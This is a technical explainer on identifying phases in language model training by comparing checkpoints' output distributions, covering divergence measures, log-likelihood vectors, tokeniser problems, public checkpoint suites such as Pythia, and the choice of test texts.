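# Identifying phases in language model training by comparing the output distributions of checkpoints

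## What is compared, and what counts as a phase

A language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Training changes these probabilities through many thousands of small updates, and developers often save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. Researchers can follow the course of training by measuring how much the predictions of two checkpoints differ, without examining the network's internals. Several groups have used such measurements to divide training into phases, such as one in which separately trained models grow more alike and a later one in which they grow apart. Most of these groups work with Pythia, a family of openly released models from the research group EleutherAI, because its developers published checkpoints from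 throughout training.

### From random guesses to predictions

A model's output distribution is the list of probabilities it assigns to every possible next token, and these add up to one. After "The cat sat on the", a trained model might give "mat" a probability of 0.2 and "floor" 0.15, and spread the rest over tens of thousands of other tokens. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text, so one can also treat a model as a distribution over texts.

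The weights of a network, the adjustable numbers inside it, start out random, and its first predictions give every token about the same probability. At each training step, the training program feeds in a batch of text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at a given step. A run is one complete training from its starting weights, and its seed is the number that fixes its random choices, usually the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in seed share the same design, training text and procedure, so any differences between them are due to chance.

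Researchers usually measure training progress using surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that occurred. In base two, surprisal is measured in bits, so a token with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits and a token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero. Cross-entropy loss, which training minimizes, is the average surprisal over a body of text. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, tracked the surprisal of individual words during training. Assigning equal probability to every token in their vocabulary of roughly 30,000 would give a surprisal of 14.9 bits per token. In one of their models, the average surprisal of "for" eventually fell to 4.4 bits, equivalent to a constant probability of about 1 in 21.

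The unigram distribution lies between blind guessing and real prediction. It gives each token its overall frequency and ignores context, so after "She peeled the" it still makes "of" far more probable than "orange". *Modeling the Unigram Distribution* (2021) notes that most researchers estimate it by simply counting tokens in a corpus. It matters here because language models briefly resemble it closely early in training.

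### What a falling loss conceals

A model's predictions improve less evenly than its loss curve, which slopes gently downwards for most of training. For example, in one of Chang and Bergen's models, the surprisal of "lollipop" rose early in training to a level worse than blind guessing, because the model was learning word frequencies and "lollipop" is rarer than the average entry in the vocabulary. The average loss still fell because the same change made common words much easier to predict.

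Averaging also smooths out sudden improvements. Suppose fifty separate skills each take half a percent of tokens from 10 bits to 4 bits within a few hundred steps. Each drop lowers the average by only 0.03 bits, and if the drops occur at scattered times, the loss declines by 1.5 bits in one long slope. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue more generally that a sum of many S-shaped curves with different midpoints looks smooth. They tested this on a small model that learns to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped individual examples by the shape of their loss curves, the groups matched the positions of the digits. The skill of carrying a digit showed up only after they also split each loss curve by the direction in which the weights were moving. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports a similar result for a variant of BERT,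 a model that learns to fill in masked words. The model's ability to use contexts of different lengths arrived in a series of jumps, longest contexts first, while the loss on fresh text declined gradually.

Apart from averaging, loss has a more basic limitation, which is that it depends only on the probability of the token that occurred. If the next word in a text is "tea", a model that gives 0.5 to "tea", 0.4 to "coffee" and 0.1 to "water" has the same loss as one that gives 0.5 to "tea", 0.1 to "coffee" and 0.4 to "water", although the two would write rather different sentences. For the same reason, two runs can both improve while becoming less similar to each other. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) observed this in Pythia in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. Similarly, two people who set out together ten miles from a town can both end up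 two miles from it, but on opposite sides and four miles apart.

Knowing at which steps such changes occur helps researchers choose which checkpoints to study. Each Pythia model that Fehlauer and colleagues examined has 154 public checkpoints, and analysing the internals of even one is slow. A benchmark also measures only the ability its designers had in mind. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* that a distance between output distributions can be computed without an answer key, and they suggest monitoring large numbers of prompts for changes that nobody thought to test for.

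### Three comparisons

One can take two training runs that differ only in random seed and compare their predictions on the same texts at the same step. The distance between the predictions indicates how much they depend on the seed at that step, rather than on the model's design, the data and the training procedure. Fehlauer and colleagues did this for five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and identified four phases from the distances. A small distance doesn't mean that the models are good. Two untrained models also agree fairly well, because both predict nearly uniform distributions.

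Comparing a checkpoint with a later one from the same run shows when the predictions change and how quickly. Arnold and colleagues pool the outputs of several checkpoints before a given step and several after it, and look for steps at which the two pools differ most. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) measures the change between Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart using KL divergence, an average log-ratio of two distributions' probabilities that is zero only when they are equal. After the warm-up, the opening period in which the size of the updates rises from near zero, the divergence was typically 0.05 to 0.1 bits per byte of text early in training and about 0.01 to 0.05 late. These values don't show the direction of the change, so a model that moves towards the unigram distribution and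 one that moves away from it can have the same KL divergence.

Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed, simple predictor, usually a table of frequencies from the training text, shows the direction in which the model's predictions are changing. Chang and Bergen trained four models, two LSTMs (an older design that reads text one token at a time) and two transformers (the design behind nearly all current language models). They measured the KL divergence of each model's predictions from the uniform distribution, the unigram distribution and the bigram distribution, which predicts each token from its immediate neighbour alone. (For the two models that see text on both sides of a gap, they used both neighbours.) All four models moved toward the unigram distribution and then away from it. They kept moving toward the bigram distribution for a while longer, then moved away from that too.

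Because the reference predictors resemble one another, a model can move closer to one by learning another. The distance to the bigram distribution started falling while the models were still learning unigram frequencies. Chang and Bergen measured the distance between the two reference distributions, which averaged 3.86 bits for models that read left to right. The models' distance to the bigram distribution fell to roughly that level during the unigram stage, as expected of a model that had learned only unigram frequencies. Only the further decline afterwards is evidence of bigram learning.

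Later papers use the same design but vary the details. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) takes its unigram and bigram counts from the Pile, the corpus on which EleutherAI trained Pythia. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses a bigram score, which is the cross-entropy between a model's predictions and the bigram distribution, averaged over 5,000 positions. It compares this score with the lowest possible value, the entropy of the bigram distribution, which a model would reach only by predicting exactly as a bigram table does.

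A model can retain the information in a reference distribution after its outputs have moved away from it. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) looked inside Pythia models for a single direction that encodes token frequencies. At the start of training, the best such direction did about as badly as a uniform guess, but within a few thousand steps it reproduced the frequencies almost exactly. The fully trained models still have this direction, long after their outputs have stopped resembling the token frequencies. Comparing outputs therefore shows when token frequencies dominate a model's predictions, but not whether the model still encodes them.

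### Why outputs and not weights

Although training changes the weights, comparing them directly fails between runs because the units in a hidden layer have no fixed order. Swapping two units along with their incoming and outgoing connections moves every weight involved to a new position in the weight matrices, but the network still computes exactly the same function.

*Model Merging* (2026) gives a short proof that a layer's units can be reordered without changing the output. Let a layer turn its input x into φ(Wx), where W is the table of weights and φ applies the same function to each unit separately, and let the next layer multiply the result by V. Reordering the units means replacing W by PW, where P is a permutation matrix. Because φ treats every unit alike, φ(PWx) equals Pφ(Wx). Replacing V by VPᵀ then undoes the reordering, since PᵀP is the identity, and the output is Vφ(Wx) as before.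 A layer of d units has d! such orderings, so ten units allow 3,628,800 sets of weights with identical outputs, and the counts for successive layers multiply. Nothing in training pushes two runs with different seeds towards the same ordering, so their weights could be far apart even if they had learned the same function.

This problem does not arise in the same form between successive checkpoints of one run, because each grows out of the last by small adjustments, but weights are still a poor guide to behaviour. Kishino and colleagues followed five sizes of Pythia from step 120,000 to step 130,000 and fitted power laws to how far the weights and outputs moved. For the weights, the squared distance grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps (exponents between 0.83 and 1.1), as it would in a random walk. For the outputs, they used each model's log-likelihood vector, the list of log-probabilities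 it gives to a fixed set of texts, and found exponents between 0.15 and 0.33. Doubling the interval therefore about doubled the squared distance between the weights but increased the KL divergence between the outputs by only 11 to 26 percent. Kishino and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that many sets of weights yield the same outputs, though they call their analysis of the causes preliminary. The exponent for outputs was highest in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much bigger models.

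Another advantage of comparing outputs is that it works for networks of different size or design, whose weights do not correspond. But it reveals nothing about mechanism, so if a model came to make the same predictions by a different internal process, the distance between output distributions would not reflect the change.

### Phases, turning points and bends

The word "phase" comes from physics, where it has a stricter meaning than it can have here. When water boils, its density changes abruptly at a definite temperature. Physicists describe such a phase transition as a singularity, a point where the free energy (the function from which they derive a material's thermal properties) abruptly changes form. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) stresses that no finite system can have a singularity, because its free energy derives from a finite sum of exponentials,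 which is always smooth. *Relating Theories via Renormalization* (2011) calls this the extended singularity theorem. A finite system can show a very steep rise, but a true jump appears only in the limit of infinite size. A language model has finitely many weights and takes finitely many training steps, and none of the training studies above works out what would happen in such a limit.

Arnold and colleagues say they use "phase transition" more loosely than physicists do, for any sudden shift in a system's qualitative behaviour as some parameter varies. Besides the training step, they varied the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens. In a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, they found a clear peak in the output distribution's rate of change at a temperature of about 0.5. They found the same kind of peak in a toy model that picks words by overall frequency, with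 no interaction between words. Interaction between the parts drives a phase transition in physics, so they concluded that "crossover" would be the better name. A sharp peak in a distance between distributions can therefore have an unremarkable cause.

A phase of training is a stretch of steps over which a stated measure behaves in one way, and a boundary is the step, or range of steps, at which one phase ends and the next begins. Because the definition includes the measure, the same run may have four phases by one measure and three by another.

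A boundary between phases can be a turning point, where a curve changes from rising to falling or the reverse, or a bend, where the curve only becomes steeper or flatter. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) contains an example of each. At every checkpoint, the researchers fitted a regression that predicts the log-probability a model gives to a word from the word's frequency, its probability given the four preceding words, and its similarity in meaning to the context. In Phase 1, the weight on frequency climbs steeply. It peaks and then falls through Phase 2, while the weight on the four-word context rises. In Phase 3, all the weights change more slowly and begin to level off. The boundary between Phases 1 and 2 is a turning point, so anyone with the same curve would put it at the same peak. The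 boundary between Phases 2 and 3 is a bend, and its position depends on how much the changes must slow before Phase 3 is said to begin.

Bends also depend more on the choice of axes than peaks do. A peak stays at the same step whether the step axis is linear or logarithmic. But a quantity that grows with the logarithm of the step count is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, while on a linear axis it rises steeply and then flattens, with what looks like a boundary in between.

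## Choosing a distance between output distributions

The shape of a curve depends on the distance measure as well as the horizontal axis. Several standard measures summarize the difference between two output distributions as a single number. All of them are zero when the distributions match, but they vary widely in their sensitivity to rare tokens, and most can't compare models with different vocabularies.

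### KL, Jensen-Shannon and total variation

The most common choice is KL divergence. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that two models give to an outcome x, which can be a token or a whole text, then

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. It measures how much longer a message becomes, on average, if one encodes text drawn from p with a code designed for q. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats and base-two logarithms give it in bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

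Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both models with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m).

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|.

Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that two models assign to the same set of outcomes. A total variation of 0.2 therefore means that the models' probabilities differ by at most 20 percentage points for any yes-or-no question about the next token.

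Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Then KL(p, q) is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or 0.085 nats. Swapping p and q gives 0.092 nats, because the weights now come from q. Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.022 nats and total variation is 0.2 in either order.

The distances differ more in how they treat rare tokens. Suppose p gives some token a probability of 1 in 100, q gives it 1 in 10,000, and the two agree on the relative chances of everything else. KL(p, q) is 0.036 nats. If q's probability falls to 1 in 100 million, KL(p, q) rises to 0.128, but Jensen-Shannon divergence goes from 0.0032 to 0.0035 and total variation stays at about 0.01. KL(q, p) also stays near 0.01, because it weights each token by its probability under q, which is tiny for this token.

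KL(p, q) is infinite if q gives zero probability to a token that has positive probability under p. This can't happen between two checkpoints, because a language model's final layer gives every token at least a tiny probability. But a table of bigram counts contains a zero for every pair of tokens that never occurs in the corpus. To compare a checkpoint with such a table, researchers have to use the table as p or replace its zeros with small positive numbers.

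Jensen-Shannon divergence is at most ln 2 (0.693 nats, or one bit), and total variation is at most 1. These limits keep a single odd token from dominating an average, but they also make both measures saturate on long texts. Small differences at each token compound, so two models' distributions over whole pages barely overlap, and both measures would be near their maximum almost regardless of what the models had learned. Arnold and colleagues use bounded measures, and in their experiments on prompts and temperature they had their models generate only ten tokens at a time.

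All three measures are f-divergences, which have the form Σ q(x) f(p(x)/q(x)) for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. Arnold and colleagues wanted a symmetric f-divergence, which rules out KL. They preferred one they call linear dissimilarity, ½ Σ (p(x) − q(x))² / (p(x) + q(x)), which is 0.043 in the three-token example. It runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how well an ideal classifier could tell which of two distributions an output came from. They compared it with Jensen-Shannon divergence and total variation on a chat model from Mistral, using the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?" with different integers for T. All three of these measures peaked around 42. Jensen-Shannon gave the sharpest peak and total variation the broadest, so the choice of measure changed the apparent width of this strong boundary but not its location.

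Weaker boundaries are less reliable because they can depend on the choice of distance. For small changes, Jensen-Shannon divergence is about a quarter of KL, as in the example above. Both grow with the square of the change, while total variation grows in proportion to it. If a model's predictions drift steadily away from where they started, total variation therefore rises in a straight line while KL curves upward. A reader who sees only the KL curve could mistake the upturn for the start of a new phase.

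### From single tokens to whole texts

The KL divergence between two next-token predictions depends on the context. Fehlauer and colleagues therefore average it over many contexts c taken from real text, and over pairs of runs, a and b, that differ only in seed:

cross-seed divergence = average over c, a and b of KL(p_a(·|c), p_b(·|c)).

They report the negative of this quantity as "expected convergence", so a rising curve means the runs are becoming more similar. Either run in a pair is equally likely to come first in the KL divergence, so the asymmetry of KL cancels out in the average.

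The KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole texts equals the expected sum of their per-token divergences along a text written by the first model (Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*). If the contexts come from human writing instead, the sum is only an approximation, because the first model might rarely have produced those contexts. Whole-text values also need to be divided by length, because the sum grows with the number of tokens. At 0.05 nats per token, two models are 10 nats apart on a text of 200 tokens and 100 nats apart on one of 2,000.

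### Why correlations can mislead

It takes less compute to record each model's surprisal at the tokens that occur in the text and correlate the two lists. Several earlier studies of training compared seeds this way. Fehlauer and colleagues object that the correlation can be low when two models are nearly identical and high when they are far apart, and they give an example of each.

The first example is a pair of untrained models, whose predictions are nearly uniform with small random deviations. The deviations in one model are unrelated to those in the other, so the correlation between the models' surprisals is near zero however close to uniform both models are. KL divergence correctly puts the two models close together.

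The second example is a pair of unigram models that differ only in temperature. Changing the temperature from 1 to T makes each token's new probability proportional to the old one raised to the power 1/T. Each new surprisal is then the old one multiplied by 1/T, plus a constant, so the old and new surprisals correlate perfectly. For example, if the token frequencies are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes the probabilities to about (0.91, 0.07, 0.02). The KL divergence between the two models is 0.186 nats, more than twice as large as in the earlier example, but the correlation is exactly one.

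The first problem matters more for finding phases, since every run begins with an untrained model. A correlation curve starts near zero, which makes the opening steps look like a period of strong disagreement. Correlations can still help show whether two models have high loss on the same tokens. Earlier studies also found the highest correlations at about the steps where Fehlauer and colleagues, using KL, saw runs grow most alike, so the two measures agree about that stretch of training.

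### Log-likelihood vectors

Computing the exact KL divergence between two checkpoints would require a sum over every possible text, and a Pythia run with 154 checkpoints contains 11,781 pairs. The method of Oyama and colleagues avoids both problems because each model only has to score the same fixed set of texts once.

The log-likelihood ℓ_i(x) of a text x under model i is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives to the text's successive tokens. A model's log-likelihoods on N texts form its log-likelihood vector. Stacking these vectors gives a matrix with one row per model and one column per text.

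The next step is to double-centre the matrix. Subtracting each row's mean removes the model's average score, and then subtracting each column's mean removes how easy or hard that text is for the models in general. If v_i is the resulting row for model i, then

2 KL(p_i, p_j) ≈ ‖v_i − v_j‖² / N.

In words, the squared distance between two rows, divided by the number of texts, is about twice the KL divergence between the models.

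To see why, let d(x) = ℓ_i(x) − ℓ_j(x) be the difference between the two models' scores for a text x. Subtracting one row from the other cancels the column means, which are the same for both models, and leaves d(x) minus its average. The right-hand side of the formula is therefore the variance of d over the N texts.

We still need to show that this variance is about twice the KL divergence. By definition, KL(p_i, p_j) is the mean of d over texts drawn from p_i. Since p_j(x) = p_i(x)e^(−d(x)) and the probabilities in p_j add up to one, the mean of e^(−d) over the same texts is exactly one. When d is small, e^(−d) is roughly 1 − d + d²/2, and the mean of this expression is close to one only if the mean of d is about half the mean of d². The square of the mean of d is negligible compared with the mean of d², so the variance is about equal to the mean of d², which is about 2 KL(p_i, p_j).

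This argument uses texts drawn from p_i, whereas the method uses a fixed set from another source. Oyama and colleagues prove that the substitution introduces little error if both models are close to the distribution that produced the texts. The three-token example gives an idea of the error. Half the variance of the log-ratio is 0.076 with weights from p, 0.097 with weights from q and 0.091 with weights from the average of the two. The true values are 0.085 and 0.092.

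The method uses the same kind of data as a correlation of surprisals, but it handles both of Fehlauer and colleagues' examples correctly. Two untrained models give almost the same score to every text, so the difference between their scores hardly varies across texts and the distance is small. The scores of two unigram models at different temperatures differ more on some texts than on others, so the distance is large.

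The approximation gets worse as models move away from the distribution of the texts, and the earliest checkpoints are the furthest from it. Centring also discards the difference between two models' average log-likelihoods, which is the difference in their loss. Loss falls fastest early in training, but the fall affects the distance only to the extent that it varies across texts. Log-likelihood vectors are therefore better suited to later training, and per-token KL divergence is the safer choice for the early steps.

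Oyama and colleagues checked their distance on real models in two ways. They first compared Meta's Llama 2 7B with its chat version. For each text, they computed the exact sum of per-token KL divergences and a token-level variant of their distance, which treats the tokens of that single text as the items to score. The two correlated at 0.893. Then, across 287 models that share Llama 2's tokeniser, they found a correlation of 0.904 between the whole-text and token-level distances. This second check compares two approximations, because they could not compute the exact whole-text value. Neither result shows that the distances are the right size, since the correlation would be just as high if every estimate were double the true value. Oyama and colleagues say that the token-level variant tends to overestimate KL.

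The sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of texts. With 10,000 texts, Kishino and colleagues report standard errors of about 2 to 4 percent of the estimates for the Pythia models. They also repeated their comparison of 410-million-parameter checkpoints on a fresh sample of 10,000 texts from the same corpus, and the new distances correlated with the old ones at 0.99. They did not try texts from other domains, where the results could differ. Oyama and colleagues scored 10,000 texts with a 7-billion-parameter model in about ten minutes on one graphics processor.

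### How large a typical distance is

Whole-text KL divergences are hard to interpret without dividing them by text length. The 10,000 texts average 972 bytes, so a divergence of 1,000 nats per text is 1.48 bits per byte. Kishino and colleagues used bits per byte to measure how much various changes to a model affect its output distribution.

| What differs | Models compared | KL divergence (bits per byte) |
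|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Final checkpoints of seven Pythia 410M runs | About 0.1 |
| Model size | Final Pythia checkpoints, 410M to 6.9B | 0.15 to 1.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 66 pairs of a base model and its fine-tuned version | Median 0.40 |
| Rounding weights to 8 bits (quantisation) | 50 widely downloaded models, before and after | Median 0.44 |
| Any difference within a model type | Random pairs of the same type | Median 0.95 |
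| Any difference at all | Random pairs across all types | Median 2.2 |

Kishino and colleagues estimate the entropy of the texts, the number of bits per byte that a perfect predictor would need, at 0.71. They took this figure from the model with the lowest average loss, so the true entropy is probably lower. Changing the seed of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model shifts its predictions by about a seventh of this estimate. The gap between models grows steadily with the difference in size, from 0.28 between the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models to 1.7 between the 410-million and 6.9-billion-parameter models.

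The rows come from different sets of models, so they can't be read as a single scale. For example, the table doesn't show that quantising a Pythia 410M model would change it four times as much as retraining it with a new seed, because the comparison didn't include quantised versions of those Pythia runs. Some distances are also far above the median. Fine-tuning has a median of 0.40 but a mean of 1.5, so a few of the 66 pairs must be extremely far apart.

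The quantisation figure of 0.44 bits per byte looks high. It is more than 60 percent of the estimated entropy, yet 8-bit quantisation usually does little harm to a model's performance. The change is systematic, since quantisation moved the log-likelihood vectors of eight Llama 2 models in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 would mean identical directions). But the variance formula may exaggerate the size of the change, so the scale seems better suited to rough comparisons than to exact measurements of the extra bits needed to encode text.

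### Models with different tokenisers

Different model families use different tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens. One might keep "probability" whole while another splits it into "prob" and "ability". KL divergence sums over a shared list of outcomes, so it can't compare the next-token predictions of models with different tokenisers. Dividing by the number of tokens doesn't fix this, because a model with longer tokens makes fewer and harder predictions per page. Pythia models share a tokeniser, so Fehlauer and colleagues could compare them with one another but not with models from other families.

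A tokeniser can produce a misleading boundary even within a single model family. Arnold and colleagues prompted several models with a bare number and looked for abrupt changes in the output as the number increased. Every Pythia model showed an abrupt change between 2020 and 2021, probably because Pythia's tokeniser encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token and those from 2021 upwards as two. Llama and Mistral models, whose tokenisers don't treat common numbers differently from rare ones, showed no change at that point.

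One remedy is to convert token probabilities into word probabilities. This is not straightforward, because tokenisers such as Pythia's mark where a word begins, usually with a leading space, but not where it ends. After the token "mat", the word may be finished or may continue as "matron". Suppose "mat" has a probability of 0.10 and "ron" follows it 40 percent of the time. Multiplying token probabilities gives 0.10 for the word "mat" and 0.04 for "matron", a total of 0.14, although both words start with the token "mat" and so should total at most 0.10. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) proves that word probabilities computed this way can fail to add up to one, in which case KL divergence is no longer valid.

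Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derive the correction. Let B be the total probability that a model gives to tokens that would begin a new word. Then

P(word | context) = P(its tokens | context) × B(after the word) / B(before the word).

In the example, B is 0.6 after "mat" and, if the context makes a new word certain, 1 before it. The word's probability then drops to 0.06. The extra terms come from the same pass through the model, so the correction requires almost no extra computation. When Pimentel and Meister applied it to two earlier studies in linguistics, the measured quantities changed by statistically significant amounts, but the studies' conclusions still held.

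The correction gives the probability of any one word, but KL divergence requires a sum over all words, and a model could produce infinitely many strings of letters. Researchers can avoid computing this sum by sampling. *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?* (2025) estimates the uncertainty of a model's next word by drawing up to 20 tokens, stopping when the word ends, and repeating this many times. One could estimate word-level KL divergence similarly, by drawing words from one model and averaging the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for each word.

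Comparing predictions over bytes avoids the endless list of possible words, because a byte has only 256 possible values. Fehlauer and colleagues cite work by Phan and colleagues (2025) on converting token predictions to byte predictions, but leave both byte-level and word-level comparisons for later research.

When models use different tokenisers, it is often simpler to compare the probabilities they assign to whole texts. Dividing each text's log-probability by its length in bytes puts the results on a common scale. The scores are approximate because a model could also produce the same text through an unusual sequence of tokens, and a full calculation would add up the probabilities of all the sequences that produce it. Oyama and colleagues compared 1,018 models from many families this way. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) uses the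 same approximation to measure how close a small GPT-style model comes to Google's Gemma-2B during training.

If the question is narrow enough, one can compare the probabilities of just a few complete sentences. Fehlauer and colleagues do this with BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. They divide each sentence's probability by the sum for the pair, which gives a distribution over two outcomes, and then compute the KL divergence between models. They used this only between Pythia models, but it would also work for models with different tokenisers, because the outcomes are whole sentences and so are the same for every model.

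The best choice therefore depends on the models and on the part of training under study:

| Comparison | Suitable distance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with the same tokeniser and different seeds | Per-token KL, averaged over contexts and over both orders | Rare tokens can have a large effect |
| Nearby checkpoints of one run, on chosen prompts | Jensen-Shannon, total variation or linear dissimilarity | Saturates when outputs are long |
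| Many checkpoints, seeds or sizes at once | Log-likelihood vectors | Unreliable early in training |
| A checkpoint and a table of frequencies | KL with the table first, or with its zeros replaced | The result depends on the order or on the replacement values |
| Models with different tokenisers | Whole-text log-likelihoods, per byte | The result depends on the choice of texts |

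## Assembling runs, checkpoints and test texts

Few research groups can afford to train the same language model ten times and keep hundreds of checkpoints from each run. Most download checkpoints that others have published, so they can compare only the sizes, seeds and steps that are available. They also have to choose texts on which to compare the models, and check that the files match their labels.

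### The public suites

Pythia comes in ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained every size on the Pile, about 300 billion tokens of English documents, for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each. Each run has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0 (before training), at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step. The original suite has only one run per size, so researchers can use it to compare successive checkpoints, or a checkpoint with a frequency table, but not different seeds.

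Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine more runs at each of the five smallest sizes, up to 410 million parameters, to make seed comparisons possible. They changed only the seed and kept the same code, settings and corpus. The training software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so each run trains on the same documents, cut and joined differently. Counting the original, each size has ten runs, or 45 pairs to compare at every step.

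MultiBERT has more seeds but far fewer checkpoints. Van der Wal and colleagues note that only five of its 25 BERT runs have intermediate checkpoints, with 28 each. Fehlauer and colleagues found none between steps 0 and 20,000, so researchers can't use MultiBERT to study the start of training. Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) released ten runs of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with 600 checkpoints per run. Madaan and colleagues (2024) trained ten much larger models using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 architecture, but had not published their checkpoints when PolyPythia came out.

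Studies of larger models can use OLMo-2 and OLMo-3, from the Allen Institute for AI. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared the order in which these models, Pythia and two models from the LLM360 project learn 91 simple tasks. It used one run of each model, so some of the differences it found could be due to chance. The Allen Institute's DataDecide suite varies the training text, with 25 corpora and models of up to a billion parameters. Michaelov and colleagues trained their Parc models to compare architectures.

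| Suite | Sizes | Runs | Checkpoints per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Ten, from 14M to 12B | One per size | 154 |
| PolyPythia | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M, 410M | Ten per size, with the original | 154, at the same steps as Pythia |
| MultiBERT | One (BERT-base) | 25 | 28, for five of the runs |
| GPT-2 retrained by Karamcheti and colleagues | 124M, 355M | Ten in total | 600 |
| OLMo-2 and OLMo-3, as sampled for the study of 91 tasks | 1B, 7B, 13B (OLMo-2); 7B (OLMo-3) | One per size | About 20 |

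### What the gaps between checkpoints hide

From step 1,000 onwards, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 updates, or 2.1 billion tokens, apart. If a distance rose and fell back between two consecutive checkpoints, the curve would not show it.

Pythia's warm-up ends at step 1,430, between the checkpoints at 1,000 and 2,000. If a change first shows up at step 2,000, the public files can't show whether it began before or after the warm-up ended.

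Gaps between checkpoints can hide a phase of training. Small Pythia models go through a stretch in which they do worse than chance at indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to end a sentence such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave the keys to" with "Mary". The public checkpoints were too far apart to resolve this stretch, according to *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, a Hugging Face page by teys7007. The retrained model has a checkpoint every 50 steps through that part of training, and its performance on the task is lowest at step 2,850. This is a single run with its own seed, so the low point of the original run could be somewhat earlier or later.

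Researchers often skip some of the available checkpoints to save computing time. Fehlauer and colleagues used 19 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, at steps that roughly double each time. They found that runs were most alike at about step 256 and stopped growing apart at about step 2,000. The neighbouring checkpoints in their sample place the first turning point between steps 128 and 512, and the second between steps 1,000 and 4,000. The unused checkpoint at step 3,000 could narrow the second range, but Pythia has no other checkpoints that would narrow the first.

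Liu and colleagues sampled checkpoints roughly every 20 billion tokens, or about 9,500 Pythia steps. This may be enough to rank skills by when they appear, but it skips both turning points that Fehlauer and colleagues found. The spacing of checkpoints also determines what "short-term" means in studies of training. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) tested whether a model's recent weight changes predict its next ones. For Pythia, the smallest change they could observe was the sum of 1,000 updates, and they looked 5,000 steps ahead.

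### Choosing the texts

Test texts should preferably be held out from training. Runs with different seeds train on a given passage at different steps, so two runs could differ on it because only one has already trained on it. Fehlauer and colleagues used the Pile's validation set, which is separate from the training data. Kishino and colleagues drew their texts from the Pile more generally, so the models may have trained on some of them. The effect is probably small, because Pythia's training makes slightly less than one pass through the Pile.

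Kishino and colleagues also used about 500 times as much text as Fehlauer and colleagues. Their 10,000 texts total 9.7 million bytes, or about 2.4 million tokens at four bytes per token, compared with 4,662 tokens for Fehlauer and colleagues. However, Fehlauer and colleagues get more information from each token because they compute an exact KL divergence at each one, while Kishino and colleagues estimate the divergence using only one log-likelihood per model for each text.

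A few thousand tokens of test text are probably enough for the first few hundred training steps, when models largely ignore context. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the divergence between runs varied little between contexts during these steps and much more afterwards. In their examples of individual tokens, the divergence ranges from 0.013 for the fragment "ptions" to 2.87 for "LEY". With differences this large, a few unusual tokens can shift the average of a small sample.

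The number of tokens also overstates the amount of evidence, because tokens from one document are not independent. If two runs disagree about a name in the first paragraph, they will probably disagree about it again in the fifth. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If n tokens come from documents of m tokens each, and ρ is the correlation between the divergences at two tokens of the same document, the sample is worth only about

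n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tokens. Suppose that 4,662 tokens came from ten documents of equal length and that ρ were just 0.05. They would then be worth about 190 independent tokens. It is therefore better to take a short extract from each of many documents than a long extract from a few, and to treat the document as the unit when calculating errors. The texts of Kishino and colleagues are short chunks of about a kilobyte, and each chunk counts as one observation, which largely avoids the problem.

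Kishino and colleagues point out that adding texts from a domain makes the distance more sensitive to changes in that domain. The sample used by Fehlauer and colleagues includes a snippet of computer code, and the sample is so small that one snippet can strongly affect the distance. A boundary in the overall curve could therefore come entirely from code. Plotting a separate curve for each domain would show this.

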